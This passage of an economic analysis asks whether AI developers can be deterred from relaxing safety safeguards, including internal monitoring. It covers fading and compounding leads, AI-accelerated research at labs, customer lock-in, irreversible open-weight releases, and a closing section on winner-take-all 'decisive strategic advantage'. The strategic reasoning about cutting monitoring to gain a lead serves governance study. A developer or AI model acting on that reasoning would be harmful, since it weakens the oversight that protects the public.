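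Moonshot's Kimi K3 may have caught up through distillation. The advisory claims that Moonshot trained it on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that its weak results at exploiting software flaws support the accusation. But CAISI estimated Kimi K3's hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so those results are thin evidence.

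### Hidden models and closed channels

Short gaps between public models are encouraging for deterrence. If rivals of similar size can catch up within months, a developer that relaxes first can't expect to keep its advantage for long after they respond. With the illustrative numbers and a discount rate of 100 per cent, leads that last three to seven months shorten the critical lag by only one and a half to two and a half months.

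However, the public record is least reliable for the leads that matter most. Epoch can score only models with enough public test results, and it notes that the leading developers don't always release their best models. Followers also can't distil a model they can't query. If a developer uses a model internally for months before release, as leading companies now do, followers can't use distillation to catch up with it during that time.

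Developers can have a trained model for months before releasing it. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate the delay for Claude Fable 5 at 114 days, assuming Anthropic finished training the underlying model in mid-February 2026. Adding 114 days to their latest catch-up times gives a gap of 8.5 to 10 months between the end of the leader's training and the follower's release. That overstates the gap in technology, because the follower also had its model before releasing it.

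The other channels may narrow too. The September advisory recommends that American developers detect suspicious accounts, share information about them and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, argued in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that abilities built on distillation may not hold up as detection improves. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimated that chip controls and the crackdown together could produce a gap of up to nine months.

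Blocking distillation would probably change little between OpenAI and Anthropic, whose terms of use already restrict rivals from training on their outputs. They are more likely to catch up with each other through shared ideas, changes of staff and money for chips, none of which an account filter stops. Secrecy about internal models is the greater obstacle to catching up. It lengthens the response lag and can also preserve the lead after the rival responds.

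### Leads gained by cutting safeguards

These measurements cover leads gained by any means, mostly better methods and more computing power. Whether a lead gained by relaxing safeguards fades the same way depends on what the developer did with the time and resources it saved.

If a developer skipped tests to release a finished model sooner, it should lose its lead almost as soon as a rival does the same, provided the rival also has a finished model waiting. This lead is also limited in size. Even if safety work accounted for the whole 114-day delay before Claude Fable 5, which is very unlikely, dropping all of it would have brought the release forward by less than four months.

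Computing power saved on monitoring works differently, since everyone knows that monitoring uses chips and the rival has no secret to copy. In the earlier example, such savings gave the first mover a lasting lead of one month over a rival that took six months to respond.

In practice, some of the research behind that lead would be discoveries, which spread like any others. The remaining lead would come from work that the rival can reproduce only by using as much computing power, such as a longer training run. A month's lead is also small for this industry. It amounts to about 1.2 points on Epoch's index, far less than the uncertainty in the leading models' scores, and OpenAI and Anthropic often differ by more than that just because they release models at different times. The rival could be unable to tell whether it had caught up, but a single good idea could put it ahead.

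Relaxing some safeguards may make a lead fade faster. Weaker security makes it easier for outsiders to steal a developer's methods or model. A model without filters will also answer questions that a filtered one refuses, and rivals can train on those answers. Both effects are weaker for a developer that relaxes only its internal monitoring and keeps the model to itself.

In that secret case, a rival might also need about nine months just to match the relaxed rules. That is too slow to deter a developer with a discount rate of 100 per cent, even if its lead doesn't last. A developer with a rate of 10 per cent would be deterred if its lead lasted seven months on average, but not if the lead never faded. The evidence suggests that leads between companies with similar resources do fade, so a patient developer would probably still hold back unless its lead also sped up its further research.

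## When being ahead speeds further progress

In the formula for lasting leads, the first mover's advantage could fade or stay the same but not grow. Yet developers increasingly use their own models to build the next ones, so the company with the best model may also improve fastest. A lead that grows for this reason, without any further relaxing of safeguards, is a compounding lead, and a matching response doesn't stop it from growing.

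### Leads in months and leads in capability

Researchers use a model to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods. Their work produces a more capable model, which does a larger share of the next round of research. A developer that enters this loop earlier stays further along in it.

Being ahead can speed up a developer's progress without lengthening its lead in months. Suppose that developer B always reaches a given capability three months after developer A. If capability doubles every six months, A's models are always 1.41 times as capable as B's. If instead better models speed up progress, so that the growth rate of capability rises in proportion to capability, then capability varies as 1/(time left to a limit date), where the limit date is the point at which the formula gives an infinite result. Real progress would have to slow down before then. Until it does, B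 always has three months further to go than A, so the ratio of A's capability to B's grows as A nears its limit date.

| A's time to the limit date | A's capability relative to B's, steady growth | A's capability relative to B's, accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.41 | 27/24 = 1.125 |
| 6 months | 1.41 | 9/6 = 1.5 |
| 1 month | 1.41 | 4/1 = 4 |

In the last column, B never slows down or falls more than three months behind. A's advantage still grows from 12.5 per cent to 300 per cent, because developers make far more progress in three months near the end than at the start. Even the one-month lead in the earlier example, which a developer gained by dropping its monitoring, would grow from about 4 per cent at 24 months to 100 per cent at one month.

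Whether months or ratios matter more depends on how the lead is used. If customers want a model that can do a particular job, B loses three months of sales and then competes on equal terms. If customers choose whichever model is better, or if the better model can find software flaws that the weaker one can't fix, the ratio matters, and a lead that stays at three months becomes more valuable.

### How growth shortens the critical lag

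A growing lead fits into the earlier formula with one change of sign. If the extra payoff from the lead grows at rate $\gamma$ instead of fading at rate $\delta$, then $\delta = -\gamma$, and on the 5-3-1 payoffs deterrence requires

$$5\left(1-e^{-\rho L}\right)+e^{-\rho L}\left[1+\frac{kL\rho}{\rho-\gamma}\right]\le 3,$$

as long as $\gamma$ is smaller than $\rho$. The table uses $k = 4$ and a discount rate of 100 per cent a year, as before. Its last column adds a ceiling: the lead can never be worth more than 4 per period, so the first mover never gets more than the 5 it got while it alone had relaxed.

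| Growth rate of the lead, $\gamma$ | Time in which the lead's value doubles | Critical lag, no ceiling | Critical lag, ceiling of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3.8 months | 3.8 months |
| 0.5 | 17 months | 2.4 months | 2.6 months |
| 0.9 | 9 months | 17 days | 1.9 months |
| 1 | 8 months | 0 | 1.7 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 0 | 26 days |

Without a ceiling, the critical lag reaches zero once $\gamma$ equals $\rho$. The lead then grows at the same rate that future payoffs are discounted, so every future year adds the same amount to the first mover's total, and the sum has no limit, however small the initial lead. Even a one-day lead would therefore outweigh whatever the first mover lost from both sides relaxing their safeguards.

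The value of any real lead is limited, because markets are finite and customers stop paying for improvements they don't need. With this limit, a very small lead takes a long time to become valuable, and discounting reduces that eventual value. This is why some critical lag remains in the last column even when the lead grows at twice the discount rate.

Patient developers are again the hardest to deter. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a lead that grows by only 5 per cent a year cuts the critical lag from 5.7 months to 2.9. If the lead has no ceiling, growth of 10 per cent a year reduces the critical lag to zero.

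In the limit-date example, A's percentage advantage is three months divided by the time left, so it grows at a rate of 50% a year when the limit date is two years away, 100% when it is one year away and 200% when it is six months away. If payoffs grow with that advantage, a matching clause that works today could fail next year even if no one's response time changes.

Compounding matters most when a response takes between about one and four months, because whether that is fast enough depends on how quickly the lead grows. A two-week response to an open release is fast enough in every row with a ceiling. The nine months it might take to match a secret change of internal rules is too slow in every row, including the one where the lead doesn't grow.

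### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence that AI already speeds up AI research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on this index have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results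 from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, though other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025. AI systems could not yet, on their own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, but researchers at the company saw "signs of life".

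Doubling the rate of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers' work. In an example from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined 9-fold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold gain in one year. If computing power still only triples, efficiency has to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years' worth of algorithmic progress.

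In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, extends this reasoning. Cotra assumes that algorithmic progress has sped up two- to threefold. Progress also depends on computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must be working four to nine times as fast. They also use up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain.

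A rival would have had trouble seeing any of this from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". This suggests Anthropic thinks its rivals could copy at least part of the speed-up, which counts against a permanent lead. But as long as the secrecy works, it will delay the copying.

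### Acceleration that developers expect

Anthropic's threshold for "highly capable" models includes a doubling of progress that the company can "observe or expect", if the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Early in November, as Cotra notes, Anthropic wrote in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

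METR thinks the company may have been late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold.

The date matters for matching because Anthropic's duty to delay while it is clearly ahead applies only once it has such a model, or is about to. A company whose lead compounds would have to delay just when its lead was becoming most valuable. It would also have to judge whether competitors expected a similar acceleration, which is even harder to see from outside than a finished model.

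Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. AI had automated some parts of the work, but humans remained involved. Decrypt reported at the time that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

On 29 November, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026).

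Both accounts can be true. AI might do much of the work on each model while slower steps still limit the overall pace. Four releases in five weeks don't show that the underlying technology improved faster. Something may also have changed in the weeks between the two accounts. Kavukcuoglu gave a general description and no measurement, so the October report is the better evidence for the period it covers.

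### OpenAI's pretraining record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a different kind of measurement, the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Pachocki disclosed these losses even though doing so "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand".

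*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, analyses loss figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists two levels of loss that Pachocki singles out. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate, but takes a little over five months at the new one.

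AI may not have caused the break in the trend. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of human research at once, along with computing power it had not yet used for pretraining. On this account, the steep fall comes from working through that backlog and should level off afterward.

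Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's, but stressed that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss. Yet they scored 127 and 149 on capability, a difference of more than a year and a half of progress at the frontier's rate of 14 points a year.

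The measures also diverged in the opposite direction in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke its trend but two capability indices, including Epoch's, did not break theirs. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which could explain the mismatch, but they offered this only as a hypothesis.

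### Does the loop keep accelerating?

The best-known argument that being ahead could speed further progress comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider a world in which AI systems do all the research on AI software while the number of chips stays fixed. The outcome depends on $r$, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the cumulative research effort doubles.

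Suppose that doubling software efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research. If $r$ is 1, progress is exponential and a three-month lead remains a constant ratio in capability. If $r$ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. With $r = 2$, for instance, capability varies as the inverse square of the time left to a limit date, so a leader with a three-month lead is 2.25 times as capable as its rival when the leader is six months from that date.

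If $r$ is below 1, discoveries get harder to find faster than better software can compensate. With $r = 0.5$, capability eventually grows only in proportion to the time elapsed. A constant three-month lead then gives the leader a 14 per cent advantage in capability after two years (24/21) and 5 per cent after five (60/57). Much of the disagreement about compounding leads is about the value of $r$, which Eth and Davidson judge could well be above 1.

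Limited computing power could hold back progress even if $r$ is high. O’Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that AI lets engineers write scripts and debug failures in hours instead of days, but that they still need cluster time, electricity and clean data to test their ideas. Faster labour then lengthens the queue for chips. Under Cotra's square-root rule, a tenfold gain in labour speeds up algorithmic research only about threefold.

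The limit is stricter if one kind of work can't replace another. Anthropic reported in June that its typical engineer produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier. Thomas Kwa, another METR researcher, analysed what this implies for research. The discussion of Kwa's analysis includes a case in which researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and every result needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, their output could at most double. Some of the extra code must therefore go into things engineers would once have skipped, such as testing more ideas that turn out to be no good.

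According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is important evidence against the objection, since METR had access to internal data. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusion or how far into the future it applies.

If computing power becomes the limit on progress, that would change who benefits from a lead. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) quotes Anthropic's June report on recursive self-improvement as saying that the pace of progress would then be "determined entirely by the availability of compute". A developer that got one month ahead by skipping safeguards, but had no more chips than its rival, would not be expected to pull further ahead unless it first turned its lead into more chips by attracting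 revenue or investment. Anthropic nevertheless warned in the same report that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

### One company's speed-up or everyone's

Evidence that AI speeds up research does not by itself show that leads widen, because the rival has AI models too. The effect on the lead depends on when the rival's research speeds up. Suppose A is three months ahead and AI can double the pace of progress. The table shows the gap after a year, measured in months of progress at the old pace.

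| Who speeds up | Gap after a year | B's catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 months of progress | 3 months |
| Both, on the same day | 3 months of progress | 1.5 months |
| Each on reaching the same capability | 6 months of progress | 3 months |
| Only A | 15 months of progress | 15 months |

If A and B both double their speed on the same day, perhaps because a third company sells them the same research tool, A's three-month lead halves. If each relies on its own models, B speeds up three months after A, so the gap in capability doubles but B stays three months behind. B falls further behind in months only if A alone speeds up, and the lag then keeps growing until B gets whatever sped A up.

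Followers can often use the leader's tools, since anyone with an account can have a rival's best public model write code. This should bring the lead closer to the case in the second row of the table. But the leaders do their research with unreleased models that no rival can use, which brings it back towards the third. Followers also have their own models to help them in either case, so the last row requires another obstacle, such as a shortage of chips or a secret method that the follower can't work out.

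The recent record looks more like companies each speeding up once, at different times, than like one leader pulling further and further ahead. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist compares AI companies' public scores on Epoch's index. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, and the company moved ahead of the others. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025, and Anthropic then caught up.

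On this reading, Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, and AI assistance may have mattered less than METR believes. OpenAI's advantage would then have been a method that Anthropic took about a year to use fully. A year is a long time for a carry-over gain to last, but the gain did fade.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives this explanation some support. The earlier acceleration coincided with more reinforcement learning and with models that use more computing power on each answer. The acceleration appeared on three of Epoch's four measures. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers had not been training their models for those conditions.

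METR's own numbers are consistent with the same doubt. Its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included all developers' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Its belief that AI caused most of the current speed-up is based on evidence that nostalgebraist could not see, so the public scores alone don't refute it.

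The October findings from Anthropic and Google point to the last row of the table, with one company at double speed and another at its old pace, but they don't establish it. Each company used its own index, an outside evaluator examined only Anthropic, and Kavukcuoglu's later remark suggests that Google was benefiting too. A proper test would compare two rivals' unreleased models on the same scale over time. The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic come closer to that, but they can show which company is ahead only if both measure loss on the same text.

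A developer considering whether to relax its safeguards can't wait for such a test, so it has to act on what it expects, as Anthropic did when it applied its own threshold. Suppose A thinks its lead will either stay constant or grow by 2 a year up to the ceiling of 4, and discounts the future at 100 per cent. The longer B takes to respond, the less confidence A needs in a growing lead to relax despite B's threat to match. A will relax only if it puts the chance of a growing lead above 91 per cent when B takes one month to respond, 50 per cent when B takes two, and 22 per cent when B takes three.

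## Customers and contracts that stay with the first system

Deployment lock-in means that customers, contracts or standards stay with the first system deployed even after an equal one exists. It adds to the carry-over gain because a developer can lose its technical lead and still profit from the customers it won while ahead.

### Why customers stay

Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), in *First Movers Advantages*, reviewed the research on pioneering companies and found three main advantages: technological leadership, early control of scarce assets, and the costs buyers face when switching to a later brand. They also identified four disadvantages. Latecomers can benefit from the pioneer's investments without paying for them, and they enter when the technology and the market are less uncertain. A change in technology can give them a new opportunity to enter, and the pioneer may be slow to adapt.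 Lieberman later became perhaps the field's most vocal sceptic about first-mover advantage, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip*.

Technical leads between AI companies of similar size tend to fade, so a lasting lead depends more on switching costs. Suppose a company pays $10,000 a month for an AI model, and moving to another would cost it $30,000 in engineering and testing. If it expects to use the new model for six months before choosing again, switching pays only if the rival's offer is worth at least $5,000 a month more. If the rival only matches the first system, the customer stays, even if the first provider charges a little more. In the standard theory, which the economist Paul Klemperer helped develop, switching costs weaken competition for existing customers but can intensify it for new ones, because they will be worth more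 later.

A product has network effects if it becomes more useful to each customer as others adopt it. These effects are weak for a chatbot, since one person's conversations don't improve when a neighbour uses it too, but they are stronger if other companies write extensions for the most popular system.

| What keeps customers | What a rival's match undoes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Habit and learning | The first system's advantage in quality | The effort of learning another system |
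| Stored history | The difference in ability between the models | Past conversations, preferences and files |
| Integration into company software | The technical reason for choosing the first system | Code, tests and security approvals written for it |
| Usage data that improves the product | The first mover's position as the only one collecting such data | The data it collected during the response lag |
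| Long contracts | Its advantage with new buyers and at renewal | The rest of each contract's term |
| Adoption as a standard | Its advantage on merit | Tools and training that assume the standard |

Usage data has probably mattered least so far. *Contested Ground* (2025), a study by the consultancy Charles River Associates, found that the data feedback loops familiar from search engines and social media seemed largely absent from generative AI. ChatGPT has had by far the most users, yet Google and OpenAI kept replacing each other at the top of Epoch AI's index. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* still lists such loops among the risks to competition.

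### Consumers add a second assistant

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and it is still the most popular AI assistant, though the size of its lead depends on the measure used.

| Measure | Date | ChatGPT's share |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users, worldwide | End of May 2026 | 46.4% |
| Main assistant of US adults who use AI | June 2026 | 58% |
| Web and app sessions across six chatbots | September 2026 | Over 81% |

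The analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's global market share had fallen below 50 per cent, according to 凤凰网's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The share had been above half until January. Google's Gemini had 27.7 per cent and Anthropic's Claude 10.3 per cent. Another company, Graphite, estimated that ChatGPT held more than 81 per cent of sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

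Sensor Tower's shares match each assistant's part of the combined user count, so a person who uses two assistants seems to count twice. Sessions also reflect how often people use each one. Based on both companies' figures, many people seem to have added a second assistant but still do most things with ChatGPT, although the figures cover different services and months.

A survey of 1,999 American users supports this reading. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) found that 86 per cent had used ChatGPT in the past month and 77 per cent had used Gemini, but only 25 per cent relied mainly on Gemini. Four in five had tried a second assistant, and about 43 per cent deliberately used different assistants for different tasks.

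These habits could reflect lock-in or a preference for ChatGPT. Zou points out that conversation histories, saved preferences and uploaded files make switching harder, but the survey does not isolate their effect. People may also stay with the first assistant they try because they come to trust it. Among people who knew of Claude but didn't use it, 41 per cent ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76 per cent of its users. But some of that difference must come from people choosing an assistant they already trust.

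But habit does little to stop users from turning to a rival that is clearly useful for a particular task. Claude was the main assistant of only 7 per cent of users overall, but it was used for 33 per cent of coding tasks, close to ChatGPT's 39 per cent.

### How OpenAI lost its lead among businesses

The dates are clearer in the market for business customers. OpenAI had a head start with ChatGPT, and its GPT-4 model then led on benchmarks for about a year. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that by mid-2024 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 had briefly taken first place on an index of model capabilities. From then on, businesses had a comparable alternative to GPT-4.

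Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, tracks the share of its business customers that pay each AI company. The 2023 figure below comes from VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026). The later figures come from three of Ramp's monthly reports: *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025), *Anthropic's breakout month* and *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026). The April 2025 figures are approximate because they are calculated backward from the growth Ramp reported over the following year.

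| Date | Businesses paying OpenAI | Businesses paying Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | – | Under 1% |
| April 2025 | About 32% | About 8% |
| October 2025 | 35.8% | 14.3% |
| January 2026 | 35.9% | 19.5% |
| April 2026 | 32.3% | 34.4% |

OpenAI thus kept its lead in customers for almost two years after Anthropic had a comparable model, then lost it within months. Okta (2026) found nearly the same turning point in data from more than 20,000 organisations that use its login software. Anthropic passed OpenAI in business accounts in March 2026 and in monthly users in April. Okta profits when companies use many suppliers, but it measured actual logins, not survey answers.

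Few of Anthropic's new customers had left OpenAI. In January, each company lost about 4 per cent of its business customers, and 79 per cent of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. The share of all businesses that paid both had risen from 8 to 16 per cent in a year. By that count, about 45 per cent of OpenAI's business customers were also paying Anthropic. Ramp suggested that companies might only be trying out a second supplier and would later settle on one. OpenAI's 2.9-point drop in share in April may have been an early sign of this.

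The case can't show how many customers would stay if a rival's product were only as good. Anthropic's rise coincided with the rapid growth of Claude Code, its programming agent, from spring 2025, and many businesses may have thought it better than what OpenAI offered. The two-year delay is also weak evidence of lock-in, because it could be due to a smaller sales force or less brand recognition. Neither company is known to have gained its position by relaxing safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026), Ramp counts companies that pay but doesn't measure how much they use or spend, and its customers are mostly American.

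Programming tools show a similar result over a longer period. According to Okta, GitHub Copilot became generally available in June 2022 and gained an early lead by being first. Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code now have roughly equal shares and together hold more than 70 per cent of the market, according to CB Insights figures cited in Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers*. Copilot still has about a quarter of the market, which is valuable but far from a controlling share.

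### What a head start is worth in customers

These figures allow a rough estimate of what a developer could gain by releasing early. Between January and April 2026, Anthropic added about 5 per cent of Ramp's businesses a month, an exceptionally fast pace. The estimate assumes that a developer gains customers that quickly during a one-month head start, and only because of it. If those customers then cancelled at the average rate of 4 per cent a month, 61 per cent would remain after a year and 23 per cent after three years, so the initial gain of 5 percentage points of Ramp's businesses would shrink to about 3 and then about 1. Most of those customers would probably pay the rival as well.

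At that rate, the average customer stays for about two years, much longer than the seven months a typical technical lead might last. With the payoffs used for fading leads and a discount rate of 100 per cent a year, this longer stay reduces the critical lag from 5.9 months to 4.7.

Lock-in also begins later than the other advantages, because a developer can't win customers with a model it hasn't released. This helps deterrence when the relaxed safeguard is visible in the product. If a developer releases a model without filters, a rival's response within two weeks would leave the first mover with a little over 2 points at Anthropic's pace.

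A better model built with hidden shortcuts is more dangerous, since rivals may need months to train one as good. Gaining customers at the same pace for six months would add 30 points, nearly as many customers as Anthropic had in April 2026. No company has shown that a head start alone can sustain that pace for six months, but a developer that expected it to would be hard to deter.

### How easily software developers switch

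Lock-in should be weakest among programmers whose software sends requests to a model through an application programming interface (API). They can sometimes switch models by changing a few lines of code. In 2023, companies that build on these models told Britain's Competition and Markets Authority that switching was relatively easy, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. The authority was not sure it would stay easy.

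The most detailed evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one interface. Fradkin (2025) found that new models there gained users rapidly and that their usage levelled off within weeks. Extending that work, Demirer and colleagues found that the ten leading models of December 2025, none of which had existed in February, had about 60 per cent of usage. The ranking of providers also changed. Anthropic's share peaked at 50 per cent early in the year, Google's then rose to just above 40 per cent, and xAI took business from both after late August.

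But a customer can change models without changing providers. Anthropic's new Sonnet models mainly took usage from older Sonnet models and had little effect on other companies. Many developers also don't seem to switch when a cheaper model performs as well on benchmarks. Open-weight models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, yet they had only about a quarter of usage in December 2025. Demirer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may miss differences in quality, or that users care about brand, privacy and support.

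OpenRouter's customers are also unusually likely to switch. Many are start-ups, and the service exists partly to make switching easy. Data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service covers more established companies. The share of these companies using more than one model rose from about 25 to 50 per cent between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those using more than one still used a single model for over 90 per cent of their work. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure came from OpenAI, so the increase is weak evidence of how many firms used several providers.

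*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that demand for Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, continued after newer Qwen models appeared. A plausible reason is that companies had already tuned their prompts to it, tested their applications with it and controlled its costs. They would have to repeat some of this work for any replacement, including one from the same provider.

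Recent price cuts suggest that AI sellers don't feel sure of keeping their customers. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both announced cuts in late summer, and the effective price per million tokens fell 41 per cent from its March peak, to 68 cents. Companies with captive customers would have less reason to cut prices. However, switching-cost theory also predicts low prices while sellers compete for customers they hope to keep, so the cuts don't rule out lock-in later.

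### Whether agents will make leaving harder

Competition researchers have mostly found less lock-in among models than they feared. *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025), from the European think tank CERRE, concluded that several barriers to new AI developers had proved less significant than expected. The OECD brief found that a model typically stays among the best available for its price for only a few months, and that the number of developers with such a model rose from two to eight in three years.

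The main argument for stronger lock-in concerns agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. CERRE did not examine markets for them. An agent that handles a company's invoices needs access to the company's accounts, permission to make payments and instructions for unusual cases. It may also store what it learns about suppliers and staff. A rival with an equally capable model would have to obtain the same access and rebuild that knowledge. The OECD brief warns that deeper integration into IT systems could raise switching costs, partly through security concerns that favour companies selling many products together. *The AI boom is following a familiar script*, by the economic consultancy Fideres, argues that these costs compound as companies build workflows, skills and agents around one model.

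Individual customers may stay with the first system out of personal attachment. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) hypothesizes that people will find it psychologically hard to leave an assistant that remembers years of intimate conversations, but less so if they can take their history with them. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026), however, argues that people can export their data and let an agent of their choice use it, and that the remaining inconvenience and cost are solvable engineering problems. Programming agents could similarly make it cheaper for a company to move its software to another model, because they can rewrite and test the code that connects them.

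So far, there is little evidence of lock-in among programming agents. Although these agents work closely with a company's code, Claude Code quickly won a large share of a market that Copilot had entered first. In May 2026, Ramp said that OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, could do the same tasks more cheaply, with minimal cost to switch. Programmers can usually give a new agent the existing code and start work, though. An agent that has handled a company's correspondence for two years may be much harder to replace, and there is not yet good evidence on such agents.

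### Releases that nobody can recall

Customer lock-in benefits the developer, but some releases also affect the public irreversibly, whether or not the developer gains from them. The clearest example is releasing an open-weight model. As Demirer and colleagues note, any company with enough computing power can then offer the model to customers. In late 2025, 14 open-weight models were each available from at least ten providers. If the original developer later discovers a danger, it can stop distributing the model, but it can't delete other people's copies or make those people run its filters.

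Releasing a model's weights does little to lock in customers, because they can switch providers and keep the same model, and competition among providers pushes prices down. The developer may still benefit if its model becomes a standard that others write tools for. But this lasting gain could be small, while the risk to the public is permanent.

If two developers have removed the filters from models they run on their own computers, they can end most of the added risk by restoring the filters. But once one developer has released dangerous weights, the other cannot undo the release, and releasing its own weights in return would leave two models that nobody can recall. The first release could also permanently raise the "baseline risk" that OpenAI considers, and so justify weaker safeguards long after the first developer has returned to caution.

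The critical lag only indicates whether relaxing safeguards is profitable for the developer that does it. A fast matching response might make releasing a system with relaxed safeguards unprofitable, but if the developer releases it anyway, perhaps because it misjudged its rival, the public still faces the consequences.

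## Prizes that only one developer can win

A developer that falls behind in capability or customers can hope to catch up later, but not when the prize is winner-take-all, because the contest ends once somebody wins. Matching a rival's relaxed safeguards after that achieves nothing, and a developer that matches them sooner may still remain behind.

The prize people most often have in mind is a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate the world. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) treats this advantage as the real goal of a race to AGI, whatever technology provides it. A commercial version would be lasting control of the market for AI that can do most human work.

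### Adding a final prize to the formula

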